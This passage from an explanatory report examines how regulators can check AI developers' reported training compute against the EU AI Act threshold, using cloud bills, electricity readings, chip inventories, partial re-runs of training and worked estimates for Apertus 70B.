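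Erben and colleagues recognise this problem in their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, which does not necessarily share their views. They suggest that a regulator compare the developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates with each other and with a third estimate based on energy use. This would be easy, but they concede that it would not detect fraudulent reporting, because all the figures come from the developer. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

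They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold seems far too generous, because they say the two kinds of estimate normally differ by no more than a factor of two. A developer would already have to explain a gap of a factor of five.

To expose a consistent forgery, an investigator needs evidence that the developer can't edit. Cloud companies, electricity suppliers and chip makers all hold some.

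### Cloud companies' records

A developer that rents its chips leaves a trail with the company that owns them. Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws on interviews with six cloud companies, lists what these companies can observe about a customer's work. (Heim also co-wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, so the two are not independent opinions.) The table condenses their appendix:

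| What the cloud company can observe | What it tells an investigator | Do cloud companies collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines requested and hours used | Upper limits on N and L | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Power draw | A rough idea of U | Some do | Yes, but the work becomes much less efficient |
| Network traffic between and within machines | Which machines worked together | Some do | Yes, at a similar cost |
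| Use of the chips' cores and memory | Whether the job looks like training, which is steady, or serving users, which varies | Some do | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Chip counters for each number format | H, and a direct measure of the arithmetic | Rarely for a single customer | Yes, at a moderate cost |
| Model settings and training data | P and D | Only with the customer's consent | Unclear |

Bills are the strongest evidence, because the customer can't alter the cloud company's copy. In the example, the bill would show 14.4 million H100-hours, twice what the developer reported. The developer might reply that the other half went to experiments or serving users. The bill can't show whether that is true, because it covers everything the customer ran and, for reserved machines, idle time as well.

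Bills also don't give FLOP, which depend on utilisation. At 20% utilisation, 14.4 million H100-hours produce 1.0×10^25 FLOP, and at 60% they produce 3.1×10^25. The conversion is easy to get wrong. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives an example in which a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But with the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, that many chips would perform 1.6×10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough. A regulator who looked only at customers with 60,000 chips or more would miss some that could reach 10^26 operations.

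Readings from the machines can narrow the range of compute estimates. Network traffic is particularly useful because GPUs training one model have to exchange results at every step. If two groups of machines exchanged no data for a month, they were not training the same model together that month. Cloud companies also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which can show whether machines elsewhere took part.

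Software can also sort jobs into types from such readings. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data from over 3,000 jobs. But researchers had run most of those jobs under fairly uniform conditions. Even at 95% accuracy, the classifier would mislabel about 50 of every 1,000 jobs, which is too many for its output to count as proof.

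Some customers rent "bare-metal" machines, on which they install all the software themselves. The cloud company can then see little of what the chips are doing, though it still controls the network and can usually measure power.

If a run uses several clouds, each cloud company sees only its own share. A developer could train the model in the example on one cloud up to 9×10^24 FLOP, then copy the checkpoint to another and finish there, and neither company would see a run above 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues argue that this is impractical because each new generation of models needs about ten times more compute than the last, so the developer would need more than ten clouds to stay under a threshold set just above current models. That argument doesn't hold for the EU's threshold, which is well below the largest runs, because a developer could stay under it by splitting a slightly larger run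 between two clouds.

One remedy is for cloud companies to record each customer's rate of compute use as well as its total. They can then identify a customer with enough chips to cross a threshold in three months, even if it leaves after six weeks. An investigator can also ask for the developer's payment ledger, which should list every cloud company it used.

**Developers that own their cloud.** Many developers run their own data centres, so the cloud bills and records are also their own and can't independently confirm their account. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and whistleblower protection in these cases. For an investigator without the power to inspect, the best remaining evidence is electricity and chip purchases.

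According to Erben and colleagues, about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so EU regulators would often need another government's help to obtain a cloud company's records. They suggest that the developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company for the records as proof of compliance. The cloud company should send them straight to the regulator, because a copy that passes through the developer is no better as evidence than the developer's own files.

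### Estimating FLOP from electricity

A GPU draws some power whenever it is on and more when it does arithmetic. If an investigator knows how much more, electricity readings can be converted into FLOP:

C ≈ (E − P₀·t) ÷ e

E is the energy the chips used, in joules. P₀ is the power they would draw regardless of how much they compute, in watts, t is the time in seconds, and e is the energy per FLOP. To find P₀ and e, the investigator runs training jobs of known size on the same type of chip and fits a line through the results.

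The line is only approximate because moving data in and out of memory also takes power. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, GPUs that processed one sequence at a time did almost no useful arithmetic relative to their capacity, yet drew about 60% as much power as when they processed 128 at a time.

Each chip type also needs its own fit between power and model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Each additional percentage point of MFU was associated with 4.49 W more power on NVIDIA's A100, but only 1.21 W more on AMD's MI210. A rise of 45 W therefore corresponds to 10 more points of MFU on the A100 and 37 on the MI210. An investigator who applied the A100's fit to an MI210 cluster would badly underestimate its compute.

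Enskat and Wiesner predicted power from MFU, but an investigator has to estimate MFU from power, which makes the percentage error larger. Their A100 fit was off by 11% on average. For a chip drawing 350 W, that is about 39 W, which corresponds to 8.6 percentage points of MFU. If the true MFU was 35%, the compute estimate would be off by about a quarter, which is most of the European Commission's 30% margin.

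A separate fit for each number format and batch size cut the error in predicted power to about 1%. But the investigator then has to know the number format and batch size, which normally come from the developer's configuration files, and those are among the records the method is supposed to check.

A 2026 experiment estimated the FLOPs of training workloads from hardware measurements, as an investigator would need to do. A researcher ran 88 small language-model training workloads, with different shapes and batch sizes, on two connected V100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Software recorded the GPUs' power twice a second, along with their memory activity and the traffic between them. PyTorch's FLOP counter supplied the true totals. The researcher fitted the estimator on two-thirds of the workloads, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

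A linear formula had a median error of 15.1% using all three signals and 12.9% using power alone. A small neural network that used all the signals and the length of each workload reached 10.4%. The error rose to about 25% on workloads that the researcher had altered to mislead the estimator.

The experiment shows that power readings can give a useful estimate when the chips are busy and the estimator has seen similar work. Its error figures probably don't apply to a large cluster. The researcher used only 16-bit workloads, dropped the few that kept the GPUs busy less than 80% of the time, and calibrated and tested on the same two chips. In a large run, thousands of GPUs draw power while waiting for one another during part of each step, which two chips can't reproduce.

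Having more chips would not necessarily reduce the error, either. Random errors cancel out across many GPUs, but the GPUs in a pretraining run all do much the same work, so if the fitted line is 20% too high for one chip, it will be about 20% too high for all of them. The quoted error is also a median, so half the estimates were off by more than that.

A cloud company could calibrate better than this, on a realistic cluster and in several number formats, because it owns thousands of chips of the same type as the customer's. A regulator could ask it to do so before a dispute arises.

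The meter readings in these experiments came from sensors on the GPUs, and a developer that has its own data centre controls those sensors. An electricity supplier's meter is independent of the developer, but it covers the whole building, including the cooling, the storage and every other job.

Such a meter can still help rule out a site. At 35% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes 8.0 million H100-hours, or 5.6 GWh for the GPUs alone at their maximum rating of 700 W. Even at the chip's full 16-bit speed, the run would need about 2 GWh. A site that used 1 GWh during the period is therefore very unlikely to have trained the model on H100s. The 2 GWh figure isn't a strict minimum, because chips do more arithmetic per joule at lower clock speeds and in 8-bit formats.

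The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy consumption, but it accepts an estimate. An estimate calculated from GPU-hours, as BLOOM's was, can't serve as a separate check on those GPU-hours, so a regulator who wants one has to ask for meter readings.

### Looking for undeclared runs

So far, the outside evidence has tested a run that the developer admits to. To look for runs that it has not declared, an investigator can start from all the developer's chips and subtract what is known about their use:

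unexplained chip time = total chip time − explained chip time

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a version of capacity reconciliation for treaties between states. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would check the entries. The operator would then show that the chip-hours not accounted for in the register were too few for a forbidden run.

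Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s, and the investigator examines a period of 30 days. The total is 7.2 million GPU-hours. If job records and other evidence explain 85% of it, 1.08 million GPU-hours are left. At 35% utilisation, the missing time could have produced:

1.08×10^6 × 3,600 × 989×10^12 × 0.35 ≈ 1.3×10^24 FLOP

That is well below the EU's threshold, and it would stay below even if the chips had run at their full 8-bit speed. So the investigator can conclude that no undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP took place entirely on these chips in that month.

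The conclusion doesn't extend to longer periods. If 15% of the chip time stayed unexplained for eight months, it could add up to 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The unexplained time could also belong to a model that the developer did declare. If the developer reported 9×10^24 FLOP for that model, an extra 1.3×10^24 would take it over the threshold.

Reconciliation also gets harder as the developer gets bigger, because a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of the total. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take these shares:

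| H100s | Period | Total GPU-hours (million) | Share taken by a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 days | 7.2 | More than the total |
| 10,000 | 90 days | 21.6 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 90 days | 216 | 3.7% |
| 350,000 | 90 days | 756 | 1.1% |

The last row is realistic, since Meta announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. To rule out a hidden run on that many chips, the investigator would have to explain about 99% of their time. Ordinary failures make that almost impossible, because several per cent of the chip time may produce no useful work even on a well-run cluster, such as the one that trained Llama 3 405B. For the largest developers, the method could detect a hidden run near the size of their biggest models but not one near the EU's threshold.

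To check total chip time, the investigator needs a count of chips that doesn't come from the developer. Purchase records help, because a few companies make nearly all the chips used for large training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require chip sellers to disclose large sales and use the disclosures to map who owns the big clusters. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal unreported data centres, but Erben and colleagues would use such monitoring only as a last resort.

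Purchase records show how many chips a developer bought, which may differ from how many it used, since chips can sit in a warehouse for months or be resold. More seriously, purchase records leave out rented chips, so the investigator has to add the cloud bills. The investigator also has to count small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training methods could let groups of around 5,000 chips at separate sites jointly train a large model.

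A developer's label for a job is not enough to explain the chip time it used. If the developer says that 4,000 GPUs were answering customers' requests, its logged usage and revenue should be high enough to match. Without such checks, the developer could list a hidden training run in the register as customer traffic.

Random inspection could cover part of this gap. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for each fingerprint. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 2×10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. A run about 30 times smaller would require over 24,000 inspections a year. The scheme needs secure firmware on the chips before the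 run starts, so it can't help with runs that have already finished.

Larger training runs generally produce better models, so Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also estimate compute from a finished model's test scores and check developers whose models seem too good for the compute they reported. But developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same compute, and distillation can give a small model some of a large one's abilities. A surprisingly high score is therefore a reason to ask for records, but it isn't evidence that the report was false.

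### Re-running part of the training

An investigator who doubts a training log can rerun part of the training. This takes two full checkpoints and the exact batches of text that the model processed between them. The investigator loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the logged steps and compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. The weights never match exactly, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order and the rounding errors build up, so the comparison needs a tolerance.

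Repeating the logged training steps between checkpoints would expose a company that halved its step count. If the log lists 125 steps between two checkpoints and the run really took 250, repeating the 125 won't produce the later weights. The chain of checkpoints has to end at the released model. It also has to start from random weights, or the company could leave out the first half of the run and present a half-trained model as the starting point.

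Re-running everything would cost as much as the original run, so the investigator takes a sample. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, divide a run into segments. The trainer has to publish a digital fingerprint of the checkpoints before anyone knows which segments the verifier will pick. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is:

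1 − (1 − s)^k

If a tenth of a run's segments are false, repeating 22 segments chosen at random gives a 90% chance of including at least one false segment. In a run with 400 segments, that is 5.5% of the training. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the test would take 5.5×10^23 FLOP, more than all of BLOOM's pretraining.

Besides being expensive, a re-run needs optimizer states that teams usually delete, so the investigator would have to arrange the test before training began. Developers are also unlikely to hand over their data and weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but say one would be hard to find.

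The experimental evidence is also thin. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, about a million times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. They also cite earlier work in which attackers built false logs that passed a similar check, using less computation than honest training.

Their results support repeating the work instead of studying the log. They tried several statistical detectors on logs of training progress, and none could tell a false log from an honest one when the forger had copied the statistics of a genuine run.

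Re-running segments can't reveal a run that was never logged, because the verifier draws the segments from the log. SciCheck leaves exploratory work unrecorded by design. Re-running also doesn't cover the compute used to produce synthetic data, because the re-run starts from text that already exists.

### What the European Commission can demand

An outside researcher has to rely on whatever a developer or cloud company chooses to share, but the European Commission can require disclosure. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can order the provider of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, to hand over the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep. This documentation includes the compute used for training, the training time and the energy consumption.

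The Commission can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, in the wording reproduced by the legal publisher Better Regulation. If the compute figure is in dispute, that should cover scheduler exports, trainer state files, utilisation metrics, cloud bills and meter readings. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request.

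The AI Office sent its first formal requests under this power on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

As worded, Article 91 applies only to the provider of the model. It doesn't cover a cloud company, electricity supplier or chip maker that has no such model, although their records would be useful because the developer can't edit them. Under the article, the Commission can ask the developer for its copy of a bill but can't ask the cloud company for the original. It could instead ask the developer to authorise the cloud company to reply directly, and treat a refusal as a reason to look further.

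If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The source code could help establish the FLOP per token, but it would not show how many tokens the model processed or whether the developer had trained another model.

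Providers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request under Article 91. That gives the Commission a reason to request specific files early. A developer can call a wrong published total an honest estimate, but would find it much harder to explain why it handed over an altered scheduler export.

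Engineers who worked on a run are another source of evidence. They know roughly how long it lasted and how many chips it used, and altering the records doesn't change what they remember. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues think regulators should check whether that protection is strong enough for employees of AI developers and cloud companies.

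## Which sets of records are enough

To estimate the total within the European Commission's 30% margin, an investigator needs either the model's configuration file and a count of the tokens it processed, or the scheduler's job accounting and the chips' measured throughput over the same hours. Either pair has to cover every phase that counts toward the total. Other records are useful as checks, but none gives a usable total alone.

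| Records | What they fix | Expected error | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file and count of tokens processed | P and D | Usually under 10% | Yes |
| Job accounting and throughput over the same hours | N, L, H and U | About 10–25% | Usually |
| Job accounting alone | N, L and H | Factor of 1.7 either way | No |
| Energy readings alone | Rough GPU-hours | Factor of about 2.7 either way | No |
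| Weights alone | P | Factor of 8 or more either way | No |
| Utilisation without hours | U | No total at all | No |

These errors are rough, and they assume that the records are genuine and complete.

**Configuration and tokens.** This pair gives the most accurate estimate because it relies on counts of parameters and tokens. Most of the error comes from attention, which 6PD leaves out. Attention matters mainly for narrow models trained on long texts.

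**Job accounting and throughput.** Complete accounting gives the GPU-hours to within a few per cent, so most of the error comes from throughput. When NVIDIA's engineers compared chip counters with logged utilisation, the average gap was 2–12% for jobs on 768 or more GPUs and about 25% across all jobs. The total will also be wrong if the two records cover different hours. For Olmo 3, multiplying the quoted speed by all the GPU-hours gave a total about a third above 6PD.

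**Job accounting alone.** Utilisation has to be assumed, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as its normal range. The best single guess is about 35%, and the true value could be 1.7 times higher or lower. Epoch AI estimated compute this way for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported roughly 2,500 days of computing on one V100. Assuming 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, Epoch AI gets 8.1×10^21 FLOP. The 20–60% range would give 5.4×10^21 to 1.6×10^22 FLOP.

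A compute estimate is even less certain when the records don't show how the program used the chip. Epoch AI knows that a model called MedBERT trained for a week on one V100, but not which number format it used or whether it used the chip's tensor cores. Those two unknowns could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if the only assumption is a typical utilisation. It defines that label as a 90% chance of being within a factor of three, so a "Confident" entry in its database does not show that a figure meets the Commission's margin.

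**Energy alone.** The number of GPU-hours behind an energy reading depends on what the reading covers. If a reading of 5 GWh covers only the chips, and each drew 560 W, it represents 8.9 million GPU-hours. If it comes from the building's meter, it also covers the servers and the cooling. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 for the servers and 1.08 for the building, so an H100 rated at 700 W accounts for about 1,380 W at the meter, and 5 GWh represents 3.6 million GPU-hours. Because utilisation is also unknown, the run's compute could be anywhere from 2.6×10^24 to 1.9×10^25 FLOP.

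**Weights alone** show how large the model is but not how long it trained. The European Commission's example models processed between 870 and 60,000 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3.1 405B processed about 39. Comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is public, as Epoch AI does when few details are available, can narrow the range of possible compute.

**Utilisation without hours.** A dashboard screenshot showing 31.5% utilisation isn't enough to establish a run's total compute, because the run could have lasted two days or a hundred. A cluster of 4,096 H100s at 31.5% of peak performs about 1.1×10^23 FLOP a day, so it would take 91 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

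### How errors combine

The Commission's margin is 30% of the reported figure, R, so the true total has to lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. A range of possible totals is therefore narrow enough if its top is at most 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.86, times its bottom. Reporting the midpoint of such a range meets the margin.

A utilisation range of 20–60% is too wide, because the top is three times the bottom. Epoch AI's range of 30–50% is narrow enough, with a ratio of 1.67. Adding an error of 5% either way in the GPU-hours raises the ratio to 1.84, which leaves almost no room for other errors.

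Multiplying the largest possible errors together assumes that they all point the same way. If the errors are independent, some will offset others, and the usual estimate is:

total error ≈ √(a² + b²)

Here a and b are the relative errors of two quantities that the formula multiplies. If the error is 5% for GPU-hours and 20% for utilisation, the combined error is 20.6%, compared with 26% in the worst case. Halving the GPU-hours error would reduce the combined error only to 20.2%. The investigator should therefore work on the largest error first and may be able to ignore the rest.

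The formula doesn't apply when errors have a common cause, such as a wrong FLOP count per token in the software that logged every job.

Errors behave differently across phases, because the phases add up instead of multiplying. What matters then is the size of each error in FLOP. Take a model with 8×10^24 FLOP of pretraining, known to within 5%, and 1.5×10^24 of synthetic data generation, known only to within a factor of two:

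| Phase | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.6×10^24 | 8.0×10^24 | 8.4×10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 0.75×10^24 | 1.5×10^24 | 3.0×10^24 |
| Total | 8.4×10^24 | 9.5×10^24 | 1.14×10^25 |

The total easily meets the 30% margin, but it could be on either side of the EU's threshold. Synthetic data makes up only 16% of the best estimate but causes most of the uncertainty. Better pretraining records would hardly help, but the logs of the servers that generated the text could show which side of the threshold the total is on.

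### Apertus 70B from its published figures

The first version of Apertus 70B, released in 2025, is a good test because its developers published a token count, GPU-hours, training speed, an energy figure and the script behind their FLOP estimate. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate that pretraining took 6.74×10^24 FLOP in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. They do not report utilisation, and the cross-checks that follow are not in their paper.

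The architecture formula comes first. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70×10^9 × 15×10^12 = 6.3×10^24 FLOP

The published figure is 7% higher because the developers used a more detailed count. Their appendix includes a short Python script that adds up the operations in each layer. As printed, it returns the FLOP for one forward pass, about 150 billion per token. Tripling that to include the backward pass and multiplying by 15 trillion tokens gives exactly the published 6.74×10^24 FLOP.

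Almost all of the extra 7% comes from attention. The script includes attention to later tokens, and leaving that out gives 6.5×10^24. The useful arithmetic was lower still, because the team blocked attention between packed documents. These figures are close enough that the choice doesn't matter for the Commission's margin.

To stop the model memorising text, the developers left 2% of tokens, about 0.3 trillion, out of the error calculation. The GPUs still processed those tokens, so the token count D is 15 trillion, not 14.7 trillion.

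The step count is less reliable. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that they trained for 1.1 million steps and doubled the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens after the first 4.4 trillion tokens. Those batch sizes imply 525,000 steps before the change and 632,000 after it, or 1.16 million in total. The published step count seems to be truncated, and using it with both batch sizes gives 14.1 trillion tokens, 6% too few. Applying the final batch size to all 1.1 million steps gives 18.5 trillion, 23% too many.

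Later training phases add little compute. The developers trained the model on another 225 billion tokens in four stages to handle longer texts. If the 70B model processed all of them, this took at most 1.4×10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the main run. Fine-tuning used about 4.2 million example conversations, which would add only 0.1% even if each one filled 4,096 tokens.

The hardware formula needs a peak speed, which the paper doesn't give. The run used NVIDIA's GH200 modules, each of which combines a processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s is the natural figure to use, though the operator's hardware inventory should confirm it. The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, so at full speed the chips could have done:

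6×10^6 × 3,600 × 989×10^12 ≈ 2.14×10^25 FLOP

Dividing 6.74×10^24 by this gives a utilisation of 31.5%, near the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which would put Apertus 70B at 1.07×10^25 FLOP. An investigator who had only the GPU-hours and assumed 50% would conclude that the model was above the EU's threshold, although it was about a third below.

The 6 million GPU-hours may not be independent evidence either. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the figure is too low because it leaves out loading the weights, early performance problems, failures and downtime. They also report a speed of 723 tokens a second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs, at which 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours. The 6 million could therefore be the token count divided by a measured speed, with rounding or slower stretches making up the difference. If so, we can't use it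 to confirm the token count. An export from the scheduler would show how many GPU-hours were allocated to the run.

The energy figure provides no check at all. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 5 GWh by assuming that 4,096 modules each draw 560 W for 90 days:

4,096 × 90 × 24 ≈ 8.8 million GPU-hours

8.8 million × 0.56 kW ≈ 5.0 million kWh, or 5 GWh

The 90 days are the developers' estimate of how long repeating the run would take once the system was working well, with an allowance for overheads. The real run started on 2,048 GPUs and moved to 4,096. Six million GPU-hours at 560 W would use 3.4 GWh. Working backwards from 5 GWh gives 8.8 million GPU-hours, 47% more than the main run's figure. The difference doesn't show which figure is right, because nobody metered either one.

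### Apertus 70B with one record missing

The table repeats both estimates, removing one record at a time and using in its place the substitute an investigator would probably choose. The hardware column uses the published speed, converted to FLOP/s with the script's count of 450 billion FLOP per token.

| Missing record | Architecture-based (10^24 FLOP) | Hardware-based (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
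| None | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Layer details, leaving only "70 billion parameters" | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Token count, replaced by dataset sizes | 14.8 | 7.0 |
| Speed, replaced by 20–60% utilisation | 6.7 | 4.3–12.8 |
| GPU-hours, replaced by the 90-day plan | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Number format | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Losing the token count causes the largest error in the architecture-based estimate. The paper lists the datasets available in each of the five stages of pretraining, and they add up to 32.9 trillion tokens. But the team moved to the next stage before using up the data, and some datasets appear in several stages. Using that total more than doubles the estimate and puts the model well above the EU's threshold.

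The hardware-based estimate still works if the token count is lost, because GPU-hours times speed gives the number of tokens. For example, 6 million GPU-hours at 723 tokens a second per GPU is 15.6 trillion tokens. This works only if the GPU-hours come from the scheduler, because GPU-hours calculated from the token count would be lost with it.

Without the GPU-hours, the hardware-based estimate also exceeds the threshold. The 90-day plan used in their place includes overheads, while the speed applies only to the time the chips spent training. At 723 tokens a second each, 4,096 GPUs would finish in 59 days, so the plan allows about half as much time again for stoppages and slow periods.

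The number format makes no difference here because the speed is measured in tokens, but it would matter if the only surviving evidence were a utilisation percentage. An investigator who read 31.5% from the chip counters and wrongly assumed 8-bit numbers would get 1.35×10^25 FLOP, twice the correct total.

The weights alone don't give a useful estimate of training compute, because the number of training tokens per parameter has to be assumed. For Apertus 70B, Llama 3.1 405B's ratio of 39 would give 1.1×10^24 FLOP, and the lowest ratio in the Commission's examples would give 2.6×10^25. Apertus 70B's actual ratio was 214.

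### Resolving conflicts between estimates

When two totals disagree, the investigator should look for a cause before combining them. The cheapest checks come first:

1. **Compare what each total includes.** Only one of them may cover discarded branches or evaluation.
2. **Compare how each total counts operations.** Mistakes in counting tend to produce recognisable ratios, which the table below lists.
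3. **Check that the hours and the throughput describe the same period.** If they don't, the investigator should recalculate segment by segment.
4. **Replace assumptions with measurements.** A token counter is better evidence than steps times batch size, which is better than the size of the dataset. Scheduler records are better than start and end dates. Measured step times are better than a typical utilisation.
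5. **Do the detailed count.** Erben and colleagues recommend the simple 6PD formula in most cases and a fuller calculation when the hardware-based estimate is far from it.
6. **Ask who could have changed each record.** If a conflict remains and the stakes are high, the cloud company's copy of a record outweighs the developer's.

| Ratio between the totals | Likely cause | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
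| 1.33 | One total includes recomputed activations | Training configuration |
| 2 | One counts a multiplication and addition as a single operation, or uses the 8-bit peak for 16-bit work | The counting formula; number format |
| 3 | One covers only the forward pass | The counting script |
| Number of GPUs that share one copy of the model | Someone multiplied the batch by GPUs instead of copies | Launch script |
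| Total parameters ÷ active parameters | One counts every expert in a mixture-of-experts model | Configuration file |

The third step fails for some real projects, including the smaller Apertus model. At about 8 trillion tokens, the team switched the 8-billion-parameter model from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Training speed rose 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens a second per GPU. The chip's peak speed doubles in 8-bit, so utilisation fell by more than a third. An investigator who multiplied the 8-bit peak by the earlier utilisation would overstate the compute for this period by 58%.

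That episode also illustrates the first step. After 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply, and the team went back to 16-bit training from an earlier point. Those tokens used GPU time, but the final model's count of 15 trillion doesn't include them. The 2% difference depends on which counting rule applies, so better measurement wouldn't remove it.

### When to average

If both estimates rest on measurements and still disagree after all these checks, averaging them is reasonable. Erben and colleagues, whose 23 pairs of estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, recommend the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. It suits quantities that range over many powers of ten because it differs from both estimates by the same factor, while an ordinary average is closer to the higher one in relative terms.

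Taking the geometric mean of the two estimates doesn't make the evidence any better. Erben and colleagues write that it reduces the difference to a factor of 1.18, but that is only the difference between the mean and each estimate. If one estimate is right and the other is 40% too high, the mean is 18% too high.

Some gaps are also much larger than the average. If each gap is the higher estimate divided by the lower, as Erben and colleagues' formula implies, a mean of 1.4 with the reported standard deviation of 0.68 requires at least one pair of estimates to differ by more than a factor of two. Elsewhere, however, they say that the methods differ by at most a factor of two. The models also come from developers who disclosed enough for both calculations, and those developers may keep better records than most.

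The errors may also be asymmetrical. Erben and colleagues describe the hardware-based estimate as a natural ceiling because it normally includes all the work the chips did. If this makes the estimate tend to be too high, the mean will also tend to be too high. This matters less to a regulator that prefers to overestimate than to a developer just below a threshold.

Averaging estimates is wrong when one of them is mistaken. For Apertus 70B, the Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation gives 1.07×10^25 FLOP, while the developers' figure is 6.74×10^24. Their geometric mean is 8.5×10^24, which is 26% too high. The assumed utilisation is wrong, so the investigator should discard the estimate based on it. For BLOOM, averaging the hardware and architecture figures would give 4.8×10^23 FLOP, 22% above the architecture figure, even though recomputed activations explain most of the gap between the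 two.

Averaging *EngGPT2*'s two conflicting GPU-hour figures, 2,000 and 10,000, would give about 4,500, a number that neither supports.

The geometric mean of two estimates is within the 30% margin of both only if the higher is at most 1.69 times the lower. Above that ratio, the investigator should report both figures and, if known, the reason they conflict. The investigator should do the same whenever the estimates fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold, because an average would hide their disagreement about whether the run crossed it.

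### The smallest set worth keeping

A developer needs to keep very few records to be able to defend its compute figure later. They are listed below roughly in order of how soon they disappear if nobody saves them, although each site's settings can change the order.

| Item | What it supplies | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counter readings: tensor activity and clock speed | U | The monitoring database deletes them, often within weeks |
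| Token totals from the servers that generated or judged text | Compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data | The counters restart with the server |
| Last trainer state file from each phase, with its log history | D, steps and often step times | Someone deletes the checkpoint folder to save space |
| Export of all jobs, including requeued attempts, and a dated hardware inventory | N, L and H | The scheduler's database expires old jobs; the operator replaces machines |
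| Training configuration and launch script for each phase | Batch size, text length, number format, recomputation | A later version overwrites them |
| Model configuration file | P | Rarely, while the model exists |
| A note of what the total includes, the method and the assumptions | The inclusion rule and reasons for restarts | Nobody writes it, or the people who know leave |

The last item is the easiest to neglect. A short note written during the run can record which branch the team abandoned, when it changed the batch size and which jobs belonged to another project.

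The token count and the two configuration files are enough for the main estimate. The job export gives an upper limit on the compute that doesn't depend on the token count, and it is far more useful if the cloud company or computing centre keeps a copy. Counter readings turn that limit into a second estimate.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers keep a list of documents for regulators, covering the cluster used in each phase, utilisation, training duration, the model's design and the method of estimation. The list doesn't name the number of tokens processed, although their own architecture formula needs it, so a developer could keep everything on the list and still be unable to calculate 6PD. The final token count for each phase should be the first record a developer saves, and it fits on one line of a text file.
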